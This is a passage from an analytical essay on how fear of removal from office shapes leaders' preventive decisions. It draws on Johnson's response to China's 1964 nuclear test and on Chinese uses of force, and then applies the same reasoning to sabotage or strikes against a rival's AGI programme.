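Lyndon Johnson's advisers decided on 15 September 1964 that letting China test a nuclear weapon was better than attacking without provocation, and he approved their advice the same day. Johnson faced an election on 3 November and was running as the candidate of peace against Barry Goldwater, a hawkish Republican. Months earlier, he had told a journalist that Goldwater and China must not get the bomb at the same time.

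In August, a CIA estimate had put the test after the end of the year, and so after the election. But around the time of the decision, the agency's director, John McCone, told the NATO allies to expect it within sixty days. The president therefore chose not to strike even though the test might come just before the election. Burr and Richelson think the election made inaction more attractive but cannot say how much it mattered. They put more weight on his determination to avoid a war with China.

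The administration then played down the test. On 29 September the State Department announced that China might soon explode a device, and a spokesman told reporters that China was a long way from being able to deliver one. When the test came on 16 October, the president issued a reassuring statement that officials had drafted in advance. In the rule, this lowers B. If the breakthrough is certain, cutting B from 0.3 to 0.1 raises the chance of success needed for an attack from 57 to 80 per cent. Playing down the bomb also made an attack harder to defend, as Robert Johnson had pointed out, because the government would be risking war over something it had called unimportant.

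Lyndon Johnson won the 1964 presidential election in a landslide eighteen days after China's first nuclear test. This is weak evidence that voters forgive a rival's breakthrough, because many of them feared Goldwater more than China. Officials also had foreign-policy reasons to play down the test, above all to reassure China's neighbours.

American presidents expected the Soviet Union and China to achieve breakthroughs but did not strike, as the rule predicts for leaders with doubtful chances of success. A president who thought only of the national interest could have made the same choice, so neither case shows that fear of removal restrained the presidents.

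### What happens to leaders who cooperate with a rival

*When Doves Cry* (Colaresi 2004) tests the expectation that leaders who make an offer to a rival and get nothing in return ("doves") are more likely to lose power than those who take a harder line ("hawks"). Using event-history methods on data from 1950 to 1990, Colaresi found strong evidence that doves suffer electorally within a rivalry. He concluded that this gives leaders a domestic incentive to keep rivalries going.

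Suppose that making a cooperative offer lowers a leader's risk of removal by 5 percentage points if the rival reciprocates and raises it by 15 if the rival ignores the offer. The leader gains by making the offer only if the chance of reciprocation is above 75 percent. Two leaders who each put that chance at 50 percent will both stay hostile, even if both would like to cooperate.

The finding only partly supports the idea that leaders lose office for inaction. An unreturned offer is a visible act that can be traced to a leader, so it is more like a failed attack than like quietly leaving a rival's programme alone. Most rivalries also include at least one leader who faces no real electoral check, and losing votes matters little to such a ruler.

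A leader's reputation may also affect how much blame a concession brings. Existing scholarship stresses the advantages that hawks have in making peace, according to *To Agree or Not to Agree*, an article on how rivals reconcile. A hawk can credibly say that a concession was necessary, while critics who already think a dove is weak will see the same concession as confirmation.

### The elites who assign the blame

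Most voters know little about a rival's weapons programme, so they rely on others to tell them that their leader is neglecting the threat. Saunders (2015), in *War and the Inner Circle*, argues that the main audience for decisions about force in a democracy is often a small group of legislators, senior officials and military leaders. The attentive public generally supports the government when these elites agree, but voters tend to follow the party they already favour when the elites are divided.

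In her account, elites can hurt a leader indirectly, by acting as a "fire alarm" that alerts voters to a failing policy, or directly, by blocking legislation, holding up appointments, opening investigations or carrying out orders slowly. Hawks can punish a leader who stays out of a conflict, just as doves can one who fights. They often don't need to act, because the leader foresees their reaction and adjusts.

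Legislators with access to intelligence may learn of a rival's programme years before the first test, and can punish a passive leader at once. Suppose elite anger adds 0.1 to the risk of removal for a leader who waits, and any attack, even a failed one, avoids that added risk. With b at 0.1, the total penalty for waiting rises to 0.13, and the chance of success needed to justify an attack falls from 93 to about 70 per cent. The possibility that the breakthrough will happen under a successor then protects the leader much less.

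The same elites may also be more willing to use force than the public. Saunders cites survey evidence of large and lasting gaps between elites and the public, and cases in which the public was less hawkish. A few well-placed senators can have far more influence than the number of voters who share their views would suggest. Saunders's 2024 book, *The insiders' game*, extends the argument to presidential advisers, legislators and military officials as the main constraints on decisions about war and peace. She thinks elite politics tends to produce a hawkish bias in wartime, according to the Cato Institute's *Elite Politics Hawkish Bias US Foreign Policy*.

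The main case in Saunders's 2015 article is Vietnam. Lyndon Johnson had just won a landslide, and the public knew little about Vietnam, so fear of voters alone does not easily explain why domestic politics pushed him to escalate. Saunders argues that his main political task was to manage elites, including those who could obstruct his domestic programme. She does not directly test whether elites matter more than voters, and she covers only the United States.

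If she is right, a democratic leader's effective coalition is smaller than selectorate theory assumes, and the leader can buy off critics individually. Kennedy and Johnson each gave a senior post to Henry Cabot Lodge, a Republican with presidential hopes, which made it harder for his party to attack their policy. Who the supporters are also matters, as well as how many there are. *Sources of Leader Support and Interstate Rivalry* (2018) argues that different parts of the selectorate gain and lose different amounts from a rivalry, so a change in the leader's coalition can help end the rivalry.

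Elites can also protect a leader who chooses to wait. Robert Johnson later said that he wanted all parts of the government "singing from the same sheet of music" about China's bomb, and his papers gave officials who opposed a strike a shared argument. After the test, Lyndon Johnson's administration restricted exports that might help the Chinese programme, and officials cited a future Chinese missile threat to justify work on missile defences. These measures gave those who wanted a harder line some of what they asked for without a war.

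## Regime insecurity and the Chinese Communist Party's decisions to use force

Chinese leaders never face a general election, but they can lose power in two ways. Colleagues and generals can remove one leader while the Chinese Communist Party goes on governing, or a revolt can threaten the Party's rule. Selectorate theory and research on coups deal mainly with the danger from colleagues. Scholars of China's wars and border disputes have written more about threats to the Party, which they call regime insecurity, and they disagree about its effect on foreign policy.

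Taylor Fravel, a political scientist at MIT, has argued since 2005 that unrest at home tends to make the Chinese Communist Party give way to its neighbours. Others expect a Party in trouble to pick fights abroad to rally the public. In August 2023 President Joe Biden called China's economic problems a "ticking time bomb" and suggested that they might lead its leaders to "do bad things". Richard Haass, a former president of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argued that the slowdown could push Beijing towards more aggressive nationalism. Fravel disagrees with both men in *The Myth of Chinese Diversionary War* (2023).

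### Concessions in border disputes

Fravel examined China's 23 territorial disputes since 1949 in *Regime Insecurity and International Cooperation* (2005). In a dispute, a government can wait while repeating its claim, threaten or use force, or compromise by offering to divide the land or drop the claim. China tried to compromise in 17 disputes and had settled 17 by 2005, but the two groups differ because it offered compromises to India and Bhutan without reaching a final settlement, and recovered Hong Kong and Macao without conceding much. The table also gives the number of disputes in which China used force, taken from Fravel's *Power Shifts and Escalation* (2008).

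| Kind of dispute | Number | China offered a compromise | Settled by 2005 | China used force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han Chinese areas outside the Party's control in 1949 (Taiwan, Hong Kong, Macao) | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Land borders | 16 | 16 | 14 | 3 |
| Offshore islands | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 23 | 17 | 17 | 6 |

In Fravel's account, waiting is usually the safest choice in a territorial dispute, because a concession can look weak and a war can go badly. But an unresolved dispute harms relations with the neighbour, which matters much more during a rebellion near the border, when the neighbour could shelter or arm the rebels. Ethnic minorities live across about 60 per cent of China's territory, mostly along its land borders, where the Party at first had few officials.

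Suppose a strip of land is worth 2 to the Party, and a neighbour's help against rebels is worth 0.5 in quiet times and 5 during a revolt. The Party would keep its claim to the land in quiet times and give it up in exchange for help during a revolt. If the land were worth 20, as Taiwan might be, the Party would keep its claim even during a revolt.

Tibet is Fravel's best-documented example. By early 1959 rebels controlled most of the region outside Lhasa, Shigatse and the main roads. China had put off Nepal's request for border talks three years earlier, but in January 1960 the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top decision-making body, agreed to seek settlements based on give and take. China soon reached agreements in which it kept 18 per cent of the land it disputed with Burma and 6 per cent of the land it disputed with Nepal. Nepal allowed Chinese troops to pursue Tibetan rebels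 on its territory in limited operations. Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, offered India a swap that would let each side keep the part of the border region that mattered most to it, but the talks failed.

More offers followed in 1962. The Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign for rapid industrial growth and collective farming, had caused a famine that killed between 20 and 30 million people. That spring, more than 60,000 Kazakhs fled Xinjiang, in China's far north-west, for the Soviet Union, crossing a border guarded by 110 Chinese soldiers. Within months China opened talks with North Korea, Mongolia and Pakistan, and later with Afghanistan and the Soviet Union.

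In the 1990s, after the Tiananmen protests and during separatist violence in Xinjiang, China compromised in eight disputes, including those with the Soviet Union, Laos, Vietnam, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan. It dropped its claim to all but 1,000 of 28,000 square kilometres of the Pamir mountains in Tajikistan. Kazakhstan sent suspected separatists back to China.

China offered territorial compromises in five of the six periods of internal threat that Fravel identifies. The exception was the start of the Cultural Revolution in 1966, when Mao created the turmoil himself. China also made three compromises without any such threat, including a division of river islands with Russia in 2004.

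The 17 cases are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because most of the offers came in three waves, and each wave coincided with other events that may explain it. When the Soviet Union broke up, for example, China had to settle its relations with new neighbours regardless of what was happening in Xinjiang. Fravel rejects the explanation that China was seeking allies against the Soviet Union or the United States, partly because its offers to Burma, Nepal and India preceded the worst of the break with Moscow. The concessions may also have done the leaders little political harm at home, since few Chinese people knew much about the Pamirs and the Party controlled the news.

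### When China used force

Fravel counts 16 times that China used force between 1949 and 2005, all in six territorial disputes. He includes blockades, raids and seizures of land, but generally only where China used at least a battalion or its naval equivalent. He argues that China uses force when its bargaining power in a dispute is falling, and that this power depends on how much of the disputed land a state holds and how much military force it can use there. His argument applies the preventive logic of the commitment problem to a single piece of territory.

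The Paracel Islands in the South China Sea illustrate how falling bargaining power can prompt China to use force. Between 1970 and 1973 the Philippines and South Vietnam occupied eleven islands and reefs in the neighbouring Spratly group, where China held nothing, and South Vietnam awarded contracts to drill for oil offshore. In January 1974 China took the part of the Paracels that South Vietnam had held. Fravel admits that falling bargaining power does not explain China's assaults on Vietnamese hilltops in the early 1980s, which were meant to keep up pressure on Vietnam and its Soviet ally. Altogether, China gained by force less than 3 per cent of the territory it has disputed.

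By a rough count, China's 16 uses of force do not appear to cluster in years of unrest at home, which they should if unrest caused them. If the periods of internal threat are taken to be 1959–62, 1966–69 and 1989–99, they make up a third of the years from 1949 to 2005 and include six of the 16 cases, about as many as chance alone would produce. By Fravel's definition, China did not use force at all in the five years after the Tiananmen crackdown of June 1989.

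*China's Militarized Interstate Dispute Behaviour 1949–1992* (Johnston 1998) covers a wider set of disputes, including threats and smaller clashes. Fravel cites it as further evidence against the diversionary theory. Counts like this can rule out a strong general tendency, but they could easily miss a leader who exploited a crisis once.

Fravel argues that unrest can also contribute to decisions to fight, because leaders who feel weak at home suspect that outsiders are taking advantage of them and react more sharply to pressure. The Party could therefore make concessions to one neighbour and attack another in the same year, as it did in 1962.

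### Korea in 1950

In October 1950 the People's Republic was one year old, and American and allied forces were advancing through North Korea. Most of Mao's senior colleagues doubted that China should intervene, and Lin Biao, one of the Party's most successful generals, declined to command the troops. Mao argued for war and prevailed with the support of another general, Peng Dehuai, who took command. In a telegram to Zhou Enlai on 13 October, Mao warned that if China stayed out, the enemy would reach the Yalu River on the Chinese border, reactionaries at home and abroad would grow bolder, and China would have to keep a large army in the north-east to guard against attack. Chinese troops crossed the river six days later.

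Mao's reasoning was mostly preventive. He expected to be in a worse position later, including having to bear the permanent expense of guarding the border, much as Eisenhower worried about the cost of deterring the Soviet Union. His reference to reactionaries at home shows that he was also thinking about the Party's rule. On 10 October the Central Committee had ordered a harsher campaign against "counter-revolutionaries". The authorities executed about 700,000 people in that campaign, by the Party's own figures. The historian Chen Jian, who used Party documents, argues that Mao also wanted the war to maintain the revolution's momentum.

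Fear of removal is a poor explanation for Mao's decision to enter the Korean War. He overrode the people who were best placed to remove him, and he would have taken the blame for a defeat. China also put more than 40 per cent of its state budget into defence in 1951, whereas selectorate theory expects a leader with a small coalition to hold back resources. The theory can account for this only if one assumes that defeat would have endangered the coalition itself.

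### The shelling of Jinmen in 1958

On 23 August 1958 Chinese artillery began a sustained bombardment of Jinmen, a small island near the mainland coast held by Taiwan's Nationalist government. China's position had been worsening. The United States had announced plans to base nuclear-capable missiles on Taiwan, Zhou Enlai's offer of peaceful unification had failed, and talks between Chinese and American ambassadors had broken down. The air force submitted plans to move aircraft to the coast in January, and generals in Fujian followed with an artillery plan in April.

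These preparations show that the idea of an attack came before the summer, but they do not explain why the shelling began in August. Thomas Christensen, in *Useful Adversaries* (1996), argues that Mao wanted a crisis to win support for the Great Leap Forward. Party leaders were meeting that month to set up rural communes and double steel output, which would demand enormous sacrifices. Mao told them that tension abroad was useful because it could rouse people to produce more. Fravel accepts this explanation of the timing, and his 2005 article calls the shelling perhaps the only clear case in which radical politics at home made China belligerent.

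Christensen argues that Mao was using an enemy to get more work out of people who already obeyed him. This differs from the diversionary theory, in which a leader distracts an angry public from a failure. The famine had yet to come, and Mao was close to the height of his power, having recently forced critics of his economic plans, including Zhou, to criticise themselves. None of the leader-survival models covers his motive, because they deal with how a leader keeps power and Mao was deciding how to use the power he already had.

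Mao also kept the crisis limited. On 25 August he described the shelling as a test of American resolve. He ended the crisis when he concluded that Washington might press the Nationalists to abandon the coastal islands, which would have cut the last physical link between Taiwan and the mainland.

### India in 1962

The war with India is the strongest evidence for Fravel's argument that unrest makes leaders more sensitive to outside pressure. In late 1961 India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, ordered his army to set up posts in territory both countries claimed. By the following summer India had built 36 in the western part of the border region, some behind Chinese positions, and had occupied 3,000 square kilometres. Nehru was reacting to an Indian intelligence report that new Chinese posts had given Beijing control of another 4,600 square kilometres, so the leaders of a democracy and a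 one-party state followed much the same preventive reasoning.

Chinese leaders faced famine, the flight of people from Xinjiang and signs that Taiwan was preparing an invasion. Zhou said in June that the Americans and the Nationalists "exploit our dire straits". An American ambassador then assured China that Washington would not support an attack from Taiwan, and that crisis passed. India offered no similar reassurance. It refused talks without preconditions three times, and in early October it created a new army corps for operations against China.

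At a Politburo meeting on 18 October, Mao quoted a saying that "conflict creates communication" and argued that a counterattack would stabilise the border. A Chinese diplomat remembered him hoping for ten years of quiet. The offensive began two days later, and in November China withdrew from the disputed areas it had occupied during the fighting. In the same months, China was giving up land to North Korea, Mongolia and Pakistan. Those neighbours were willing to negotiate and too weak to threaten China's hold on its frontier, whereas India was strong enough to threaten it and was advancing.

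A shrinking opportunity to act therefore explains the decision fairly well, and the Party's insecurity helps explain why the opportunity looked so small. Mao's political position may also have influenced the decision, since he had left daily policy to colleagues after the Great Leap failed and was reasserting himself that September. But army planners had recommended force by late August, for reasons related to the border.

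### The Soviet border in 1969

On 2 March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri River. The Soviet Union had doubled its infantry divisions in the region and had been patrolling more aggressively since 1967. Its invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had shown that it would use force against another communist government. Fravel concludes that China attacked because its local position was weakening.

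The Chinese historian Yang Kuisong gives more weight to domestic politics, arguing that the clash arose mainly from Mao's wish to mobilise the country because he was worried about the course of the Cultural Revolution. Less than two weeks after the ambush, Mao told colleagues that it was useful to mobilise and prepare when facing a powerful enemy. The Party was also about to hold its first congress in more than ten years, at which it named Lin Biao as Mao's successor. Mao's remark came after the attack, though, so he may have been using a crisis he had started for other reasons.

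No one was in a position to remove Mao, so fear of removal explains little here. The ambush was also a very risky way to slow a stronger rival. That summer a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to a strike on China's nuclear sites, and in October Chinese leaders left Beijing because they feared an attack. Political turmoil also made it harder for the country to prepare. China drew up a strategy for stopping a Soviet invasion near the border but did not put it into effect until 1980, according to MIT News.

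### Vietnam in 1979

Fravel leaves the 1979 war with Vietnam out of his analysis because China did not fight it over land. Vietnam had signed a treaty with the Soviet Union in November 1978 and, the next month, invaded Cambodia, whose government was China's ally. Deng Xiaoping told President Carter in January 1979 that China meant to teach Vietnam a lesson. Chinese troops attacked on 17 February and withdrew within a month, after taking heavy losses against an experienced enemy.

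Deng was gaining power when he ordered the invasion of Vietnam. A Party meeting in December 1978 had confirmed his influence, although Hua Guofeng still held the top posts in the Party, the government and the military. An analyst who identified China's leader by title would have chosen Hua, which supports Gallagher and Hanson's doubts about applying selectorate theory where formal rules matter little.

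China's 1979 war with Vietnam fits only a broad version of the preventive argument, in which China acted before a Soviet alliance could take hold on its southern border. The historian Zhang Xiaoming adds that Deng wanted closer ties with the United States to help modernise the economy. The aftermath is consistent with Deng depending on a small coalition. He was culpable in Croco's sense, yet he lost nothing from the army's poor performance and used it to argue for replacing elderly officers. But his colleagues may have considered the war a success because the Soviet Union did not defend Vietnam. His survival is therefore weak evidence that he could have withstood a defeat.

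### The Taiwan Strait in 1995 and 1996

In 1995 the Party's rule was fairly secure, but its leader's position was less so. Jiang Zemin had been general secretary since 1989 and had no military career, while Deng, his patron, was 90 and in poor health. In January Jiang made a conciliatory speech about Taiwan. In April the US secretary of state assured China's foreign minister that Washington would not give a visa to Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, but it granted one the next month. China began a series of large exercises that summer, and in March 1996, just before Taiwan's presidential election, its missile tests effectively blockaded two of the island's main ports.

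China's prospects of unification were getting worse regardless of who led the country. Support for independence in Taiwan had risen from 8 to 27 per cent between 1989 and 1994, and in 1992 the United States had agreed to sell the island 150 fighter aircraft. Fravel supports this explanation with two crises that did not lead to force. When Taiwan's presidents moved towards independence in 1999 and 2002, the United States quickly made clear that it did not support them, and China responded only with angry statements.

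Jiang also had a personal reason to act, because rivals could blame him for the failed conciliatory approach. In the decision rule for a rival's breakthrough, b was close to 1, since the setback had already happened. Firing test missiles into the sea let him respond to the charge of weakness with much less risk than an invasion. Several accounts describe pressure from generals, but without access to Party records, historians cannot tell whether he feared for his job or simply agreed with them.

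The tests did not achieve their political aim. Johnston reports that many internal Chinese reviews concluded the tests had increased support for Lee, who won the election, and alarmed China's neighbours. Jiang stayed in power until 2002. Either his supporters did not hold him responsible for the outcome or they cared more that he had acted.

### Conduct since 1996

In *Explaining China's Escalation over the Senkaku (Diaoyu) Islands*, Fravel (2016) applies his argument to islands that Japan controls and China claims. China escalated the dispute after Japan detained a Chinese fishing vessel in 2010 and again after the Japanese government bought three of the islands in September 2012. Fravel argues that Japan's actions threatened China's already weak claim. The purchase came two months before a Party congress that chose new leaders, so domestic politics may have made restraint harder, but Japan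 chose the timing of the purchase.

China has also relied more on non-military means. Zhang (2019) finds that China used military coercion in the South China Sea in the 1990s, none between 2000 and 2006, and mostly non-military pressure after 2007, even as its navy grew stronger. A list of battalion-sized operations would omit most of this pressure.

In June 2020 Chinese and Indian soldiers fought hand to hand in the Galwan valley, and 20 Indians and at least four Chinese were killed. Beijing did not announce its own deaths until February 2021. A government that wanted to rally the public around the fighting would have had little reason to hide them, so the delay counts against a diversionary explanation, although the timing fits one because the pandemic had sharply shrunk China's economy early in 2020.

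### Political security

The Party calls the safety of its rule "political security." By the mid-1990s, Chinese scholars were already distinguishing it from territorial and economic security. In 2014 General Secretary Xi Jinping made it the foundation of a broad national security doctrine. A 2015 law lists the safety of state power first in its definition of national security, ahead of sovereignty and territorial integrity.

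In May 2025 the government published a white paper on national security that placed the Party's leadership and the socialist system at the core of political security. It also accused hostile Western forces of trying to contain and divide China. That October the Central Committee adopted proposals for the 2026–30 five-year plan that again called for protecting state power, the political system and ideology.

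Zhou suspected in 1962 that foreigners were exploiting China's troubles. The doctrine makes a similar suspicion official policy, and it gives leaders a reason to see sanctions, arms sales to Taiwan or foreign support for dissidents as parts of one campaign against the Party. But it does not commit them to fight. Most of the doctrine concerns policing, censorship and loyalty at home. Beijing and Washington also announced a truce in their tariff war on the day the white paper appeared.

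At the end of December 2025, less than two weeks after Washington announced an arms package for Taiwan worth about $11 billion, China held large live-fire exercises around the island. Its military called them a warning to separatists and to outside interference. Meanwhile, the purge of senior officers continued. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the highest-ranking general, and the army's newspaper accused him of undermining the Party's control of the armed forces. The exercises fit Fravel's argument about outside challenges, but a leader who wanted to look strong during a purge might also have ordered them.

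These explanations lead to different advice for foreign governments. If the Party started conflicts to distract its public, other countries would have most to fear when China's economy was weak, whatever they did. Fravel thinks the danger depends partly on how other countries act. In his 2023 article, he warns that putting more pressure on China during its internal difficulties could backfire, because its leaders might become more aggressive to show that their resolve had not weakened.

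## What acting against a rival's AGI programme would mean for the leader who orders it

An attack on a rival's AGI programme would be a preventive action, like the raids on Chinese nuclear sites that American officials considered in the early 1960s. A leader would again have to judge whether the attack would work, whether anyone could prove who ordered it, whether it would start a war and how soon the rival would recover. Published work on AGI and war mostly treats these as questions about whole countries. With a few additions, the decision rule for breakthroughs can use the answers to estimate the risks to the leader who gives the order.

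### The options

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang rank the ways a government could disrupt a rival's AI project. From least to most drastic, these are spying, covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres, and wider hostilities, which could include threats against targets unrelated to AI. The three writers think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary.

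Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, points out in his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that more drastic action against a rival's AGI programme does more damage but is harder to deny. Nobody could bomb American AI facilities anonymously. Sabotage might stay secret, but an act small enough to hide may also achieve less.

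Suppose that s is the chance that an act delays the rival until after the leader has left office, a is the chance that others trace it to the leader's government, and w is the chance that a traced act leads to war. Let L be the extra risk of removal if the leader does nothing, which was bB in the earlier rule. F is still the extra risk after a failed attack, now only if others trace it, and W is the risk of removal if war breaks out. Acting then gives the leader a risk of

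awW + (1 − aw)(1 − s)L + a(1 − w)(1 − s)F

The terms cover war, a breakthrough that happens anyway, and blame for a failure that others have traced. The table keeps F at 0.4 and sets W at 0.6.

| Option (invented numbers) | s | a | w | Risk of removal if L is 15% | Risk of removal if L is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | – | – | – | 15% | 60% |
| Covert sabotage | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 13% | 45% |
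| Open cyberattack | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | 31% | 51% |
| Physical strike | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 | 36% | 40% |

A leader who would suffer only moderately from the rival's breakthrough gains a little from sabotage if the chance of being traced is below about 16 per cent, and loses a great deal from any visible action. A leader who expects the breakthrough to be politically ruinous does best with a physical strike, even with a 50 per cent chance of war. Sabotage becomes the better choice for that leader if the chance of war after a strike is above about 62 per cent.

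The rule counts only the loss of office. A war between nuclear powers could kill the leader and millions of other people, so a leader who cares at all about staying alive or about the country would rate the bottom row as far worse than the table shows. Secret sabotage also brings no public credit, since critics who accuse the leader of passivity may not know that anything happened.

Iran attacked Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, during its conflict with the United States. A government already at war adds little to its risks by hitting one more target, so these attacks are weak evidence of whether a leader would start a war this way.

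Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends that officials use a scenario exercise to work out under what conditions, and how, Washington might act against a Chinese AGI programme. Stokes wants the government to examine options that include strikes on Chinese data centres, while taking account of the danger of a general war. He also recommends preparing to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China gets it first. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called strikes based on how data centres might be used in future "the height of recklessness". Once officials have prepared an option, critics can more easily blame a leader for not using it.

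### Whether the threat of sabotage would keep the peace

Hendrycks and colleagues are mainly interested in sabotage as a deterrent. They expect a race for superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, to frighten every other government. The leading state could lose control of the system and endanger everyone, or keep control and perhaps be able to dictate terms to its rivals. They argue that other states would therefore disable the project before it was finished, and that no state, knowing this, would make an open bid for dominance. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

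They think MAIM is the default because sabotage is fairly easy and protection is very hard. Moving the largest data centres deep underground would take years, cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and still not stop hackers or disloyal insiders. To maintain the arrangement, they think each side should state in advance which acts it would respond to and how, keep large data centres away from cities, and allow enough inspection for rivals to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service.

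Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, reply that such a threat would be neither believable nor stable. Mazarr restates their case in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Neither country could destroy hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. Each side would study the other's programme with growing suspicion, which could produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

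Hendrycks and colleagues rely mostly on quiet sabotage of particular projects, while the objection about hundreds of targets applies to an attempt to cripple a whole industry. Sabotaging one training run might delay the rival by only a few months. That would make s low in the rule, unless the leader is about to leave office anyway. A series of such acts would work better but would also give investigators more chances to trace them.

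Neither group discusses how the lack of a threshold would affect the blame a leader could face. Other countries could detect China's 1964 nuclear test, which gave everyone a date from which to assign blame. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, unevenly across fields. If he is right, critics would struggle to say when the rival had broken through, which would protect a leader who waited. A leader who attacked would find it equally hard to show that the attack had been necessary.

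Threats of retaliation may not restrain the side that is behind, either. Mueller and his co-authors point out that a state losing the race might gladly accept sabotage of its own AI projects in return for the chance to sabotage a rival's better ones. To deter that state, the leading state would have to threaten something worse than an equal response, and such a threat is harder to believe.

### How much a rival's AGI would change

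Whether acting against a rival's AGI programme is worth the risk depends on what AGI could do. James Fearon argues in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues that AGI would not end states' vulnerability to nuclear attack. To do that, a state would need either to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once or to build a nearly perfect defence. Destroying the weapons would mean finding submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stocks at the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could test beforehand. The rival could meanwhile add decoys, move its weapons at random or find other ways to deliver them.

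Fearon uses North Korea to show how much protection even a small nuclear force provides. The country has about 2 per cent of China's population and a tiny economy, yet no larger power can safely invade it. By the same reasoning, a China or United States that came second in the AGI race would still be very dangerous to attack. Its rival might win local battles or take marginal territory, but couldn't safely conquer it or coerce it on vital matters.

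Fearon's argument gives a leader considering an attack two reasons to wait. He argues that the breakthrough would do less harm than alarmists expect, which should lower L, and that the target would still be able to retaliate after the attack. He also objects to assuming that AGI could do anything the laws of physics allow. Someone who assumes this has no answer to any imagined threat, and could only try to destroy all such research everywhere.

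He still sees dangers in AGI. He worries more about individuals and small groups using it to make biological weapons, and he accepts that new threats to nuclear forces could lead to a costly and dangerous arms race. He also thinks war between nuclear powers remains possible, as a contest over which side will run the greater risk of escalation. If both sides care intensely about AGI, their contest over it could become dangerous even if AGI proves less useful than they expect.

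Mueller thinks leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for peace than what it can do. A leader who wrongly thinks that a rival is about to become invulnerable has the same reason to attack as one who is right. In the table, moving from the 15 per cent column to the 60 per cent column changes only the leader's expectation, but the best option changes from sabotage to a physical strike. Mueller therefore advises the leading country not to exaggerate AGI's military potential. He doubts that the American government could follow this advice well, because AI companies have strong reasons to make large claims to investors.

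Leaders may also doubt that reaching AGI first would be decisive. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let American companies get there first, then copy their work and use it more effectively. A government with that plan would want to spy on American laboratories but keep them running, because sabotage would damage the research it hoped to copy.

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash consider war over AGI unlikely in absolute terms, but they think a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from reaching it first. One possible reason is that a state that already has AGI may expect it to make an attack more effective and retaliation less damaging, so its leader might see a high s and a low w. But a leader who already enjoys the political benefits of winning the race also has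 more to lose from a war. On Fearon's argument, the low w would also be an illusion.

### Promising not to use the advantage

A state ahead in the AGI race could try to lower its rival's fears. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The commitment problem makes this hard, because the United States would have to keep its promise after becoming strong enough to break it.

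Patell and Guest give two reasons a state might break its promises once AI had made it far richer and more powerful. A penalty that looks large today, such as a damaged reputation, could then seem trivial. Its leaders might also change their minds once they had so much power, or be replaced, and one president's promise gives little assurance about what the next will do.

Patell and Guest also doubt that domestic politics would help hold leaders to their promises. They find it unclear that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit, although political scientists often assume that leaders suffer politically at home for breaking public promises.

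Partial reassurance may be enough, however. Suppose a rival would attack if it put the risk to its survival above 5 per cent. If the rival were certain that the United States would gain a decisive advantage, and thought there was a 50 per cent chance that Washington would use it, reassurance would have to cut that 50 per cent to 5. Now suppose the rival thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible, and a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get it if so. The risk is then 10 per cent (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5), and reassurance would only have to halve the rival's estimate of the chance that Washington would use the advantage. The promise also needs to last only until the rival expects to catch up.

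Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI development, while each invests enough to avoid falling far behind. He puts most weight on resilience, meaning dispersed and well-defended AI facilities and a society that can recover from serious cyberattacks or other AI-related disasters. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends preparing to withstand AGI's effects instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. In the rule, resilience at home lowers L, because a breakthrough does less damage, and a better-protected rival lowers s, so both make waiting more attractive. But much of the benefit comes years later, so a leader who pays for resilience may leave office before anyone notices it.

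### What the models leave out

Almost none of this work considers whether the leader who orders an attack would stay in power. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a game between the United States and China. The simplest version is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does, although both would grow faster if they cooperated. Adding destabilising weapons, repeated play or the possibility of preemptive strikes makes the competition worse. Dangers that threaten both countries, such as loss of control over AI, can create conditions for cooperation.

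Taking leaders' own political risks into account could reverse the basic result that sabotage is the better choice, even if the countries' payoffs stay the same. Suppose that each country gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both sabotage, and that a country that sabotages a cooperating rival gets 4 and leaves the rival with 0. Sabotage is then better by 1 whatever the other side does. If exposure at home would reduce a leader's payoff from ordering sabotage by the equivalent of 2, cooperation is always better by 1. If critics would instead punish a leader for failing to sabotage, the leader has even more reason to do it.

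Another game-theory report from RAND weighs the benefits of reaching AGI first against shared dangers such as uncontrolled AI and great-power war. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a post from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, treats the United States and China as unified actors. It calls this somewhat accurate for China but acknowledges that private companies make many of the important decisions in the United States. Treating China as one actor also leaves out the chance that a failed attack could give rivals inside the Party an opportunity to challenge the leader.

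### The US–China dialogue

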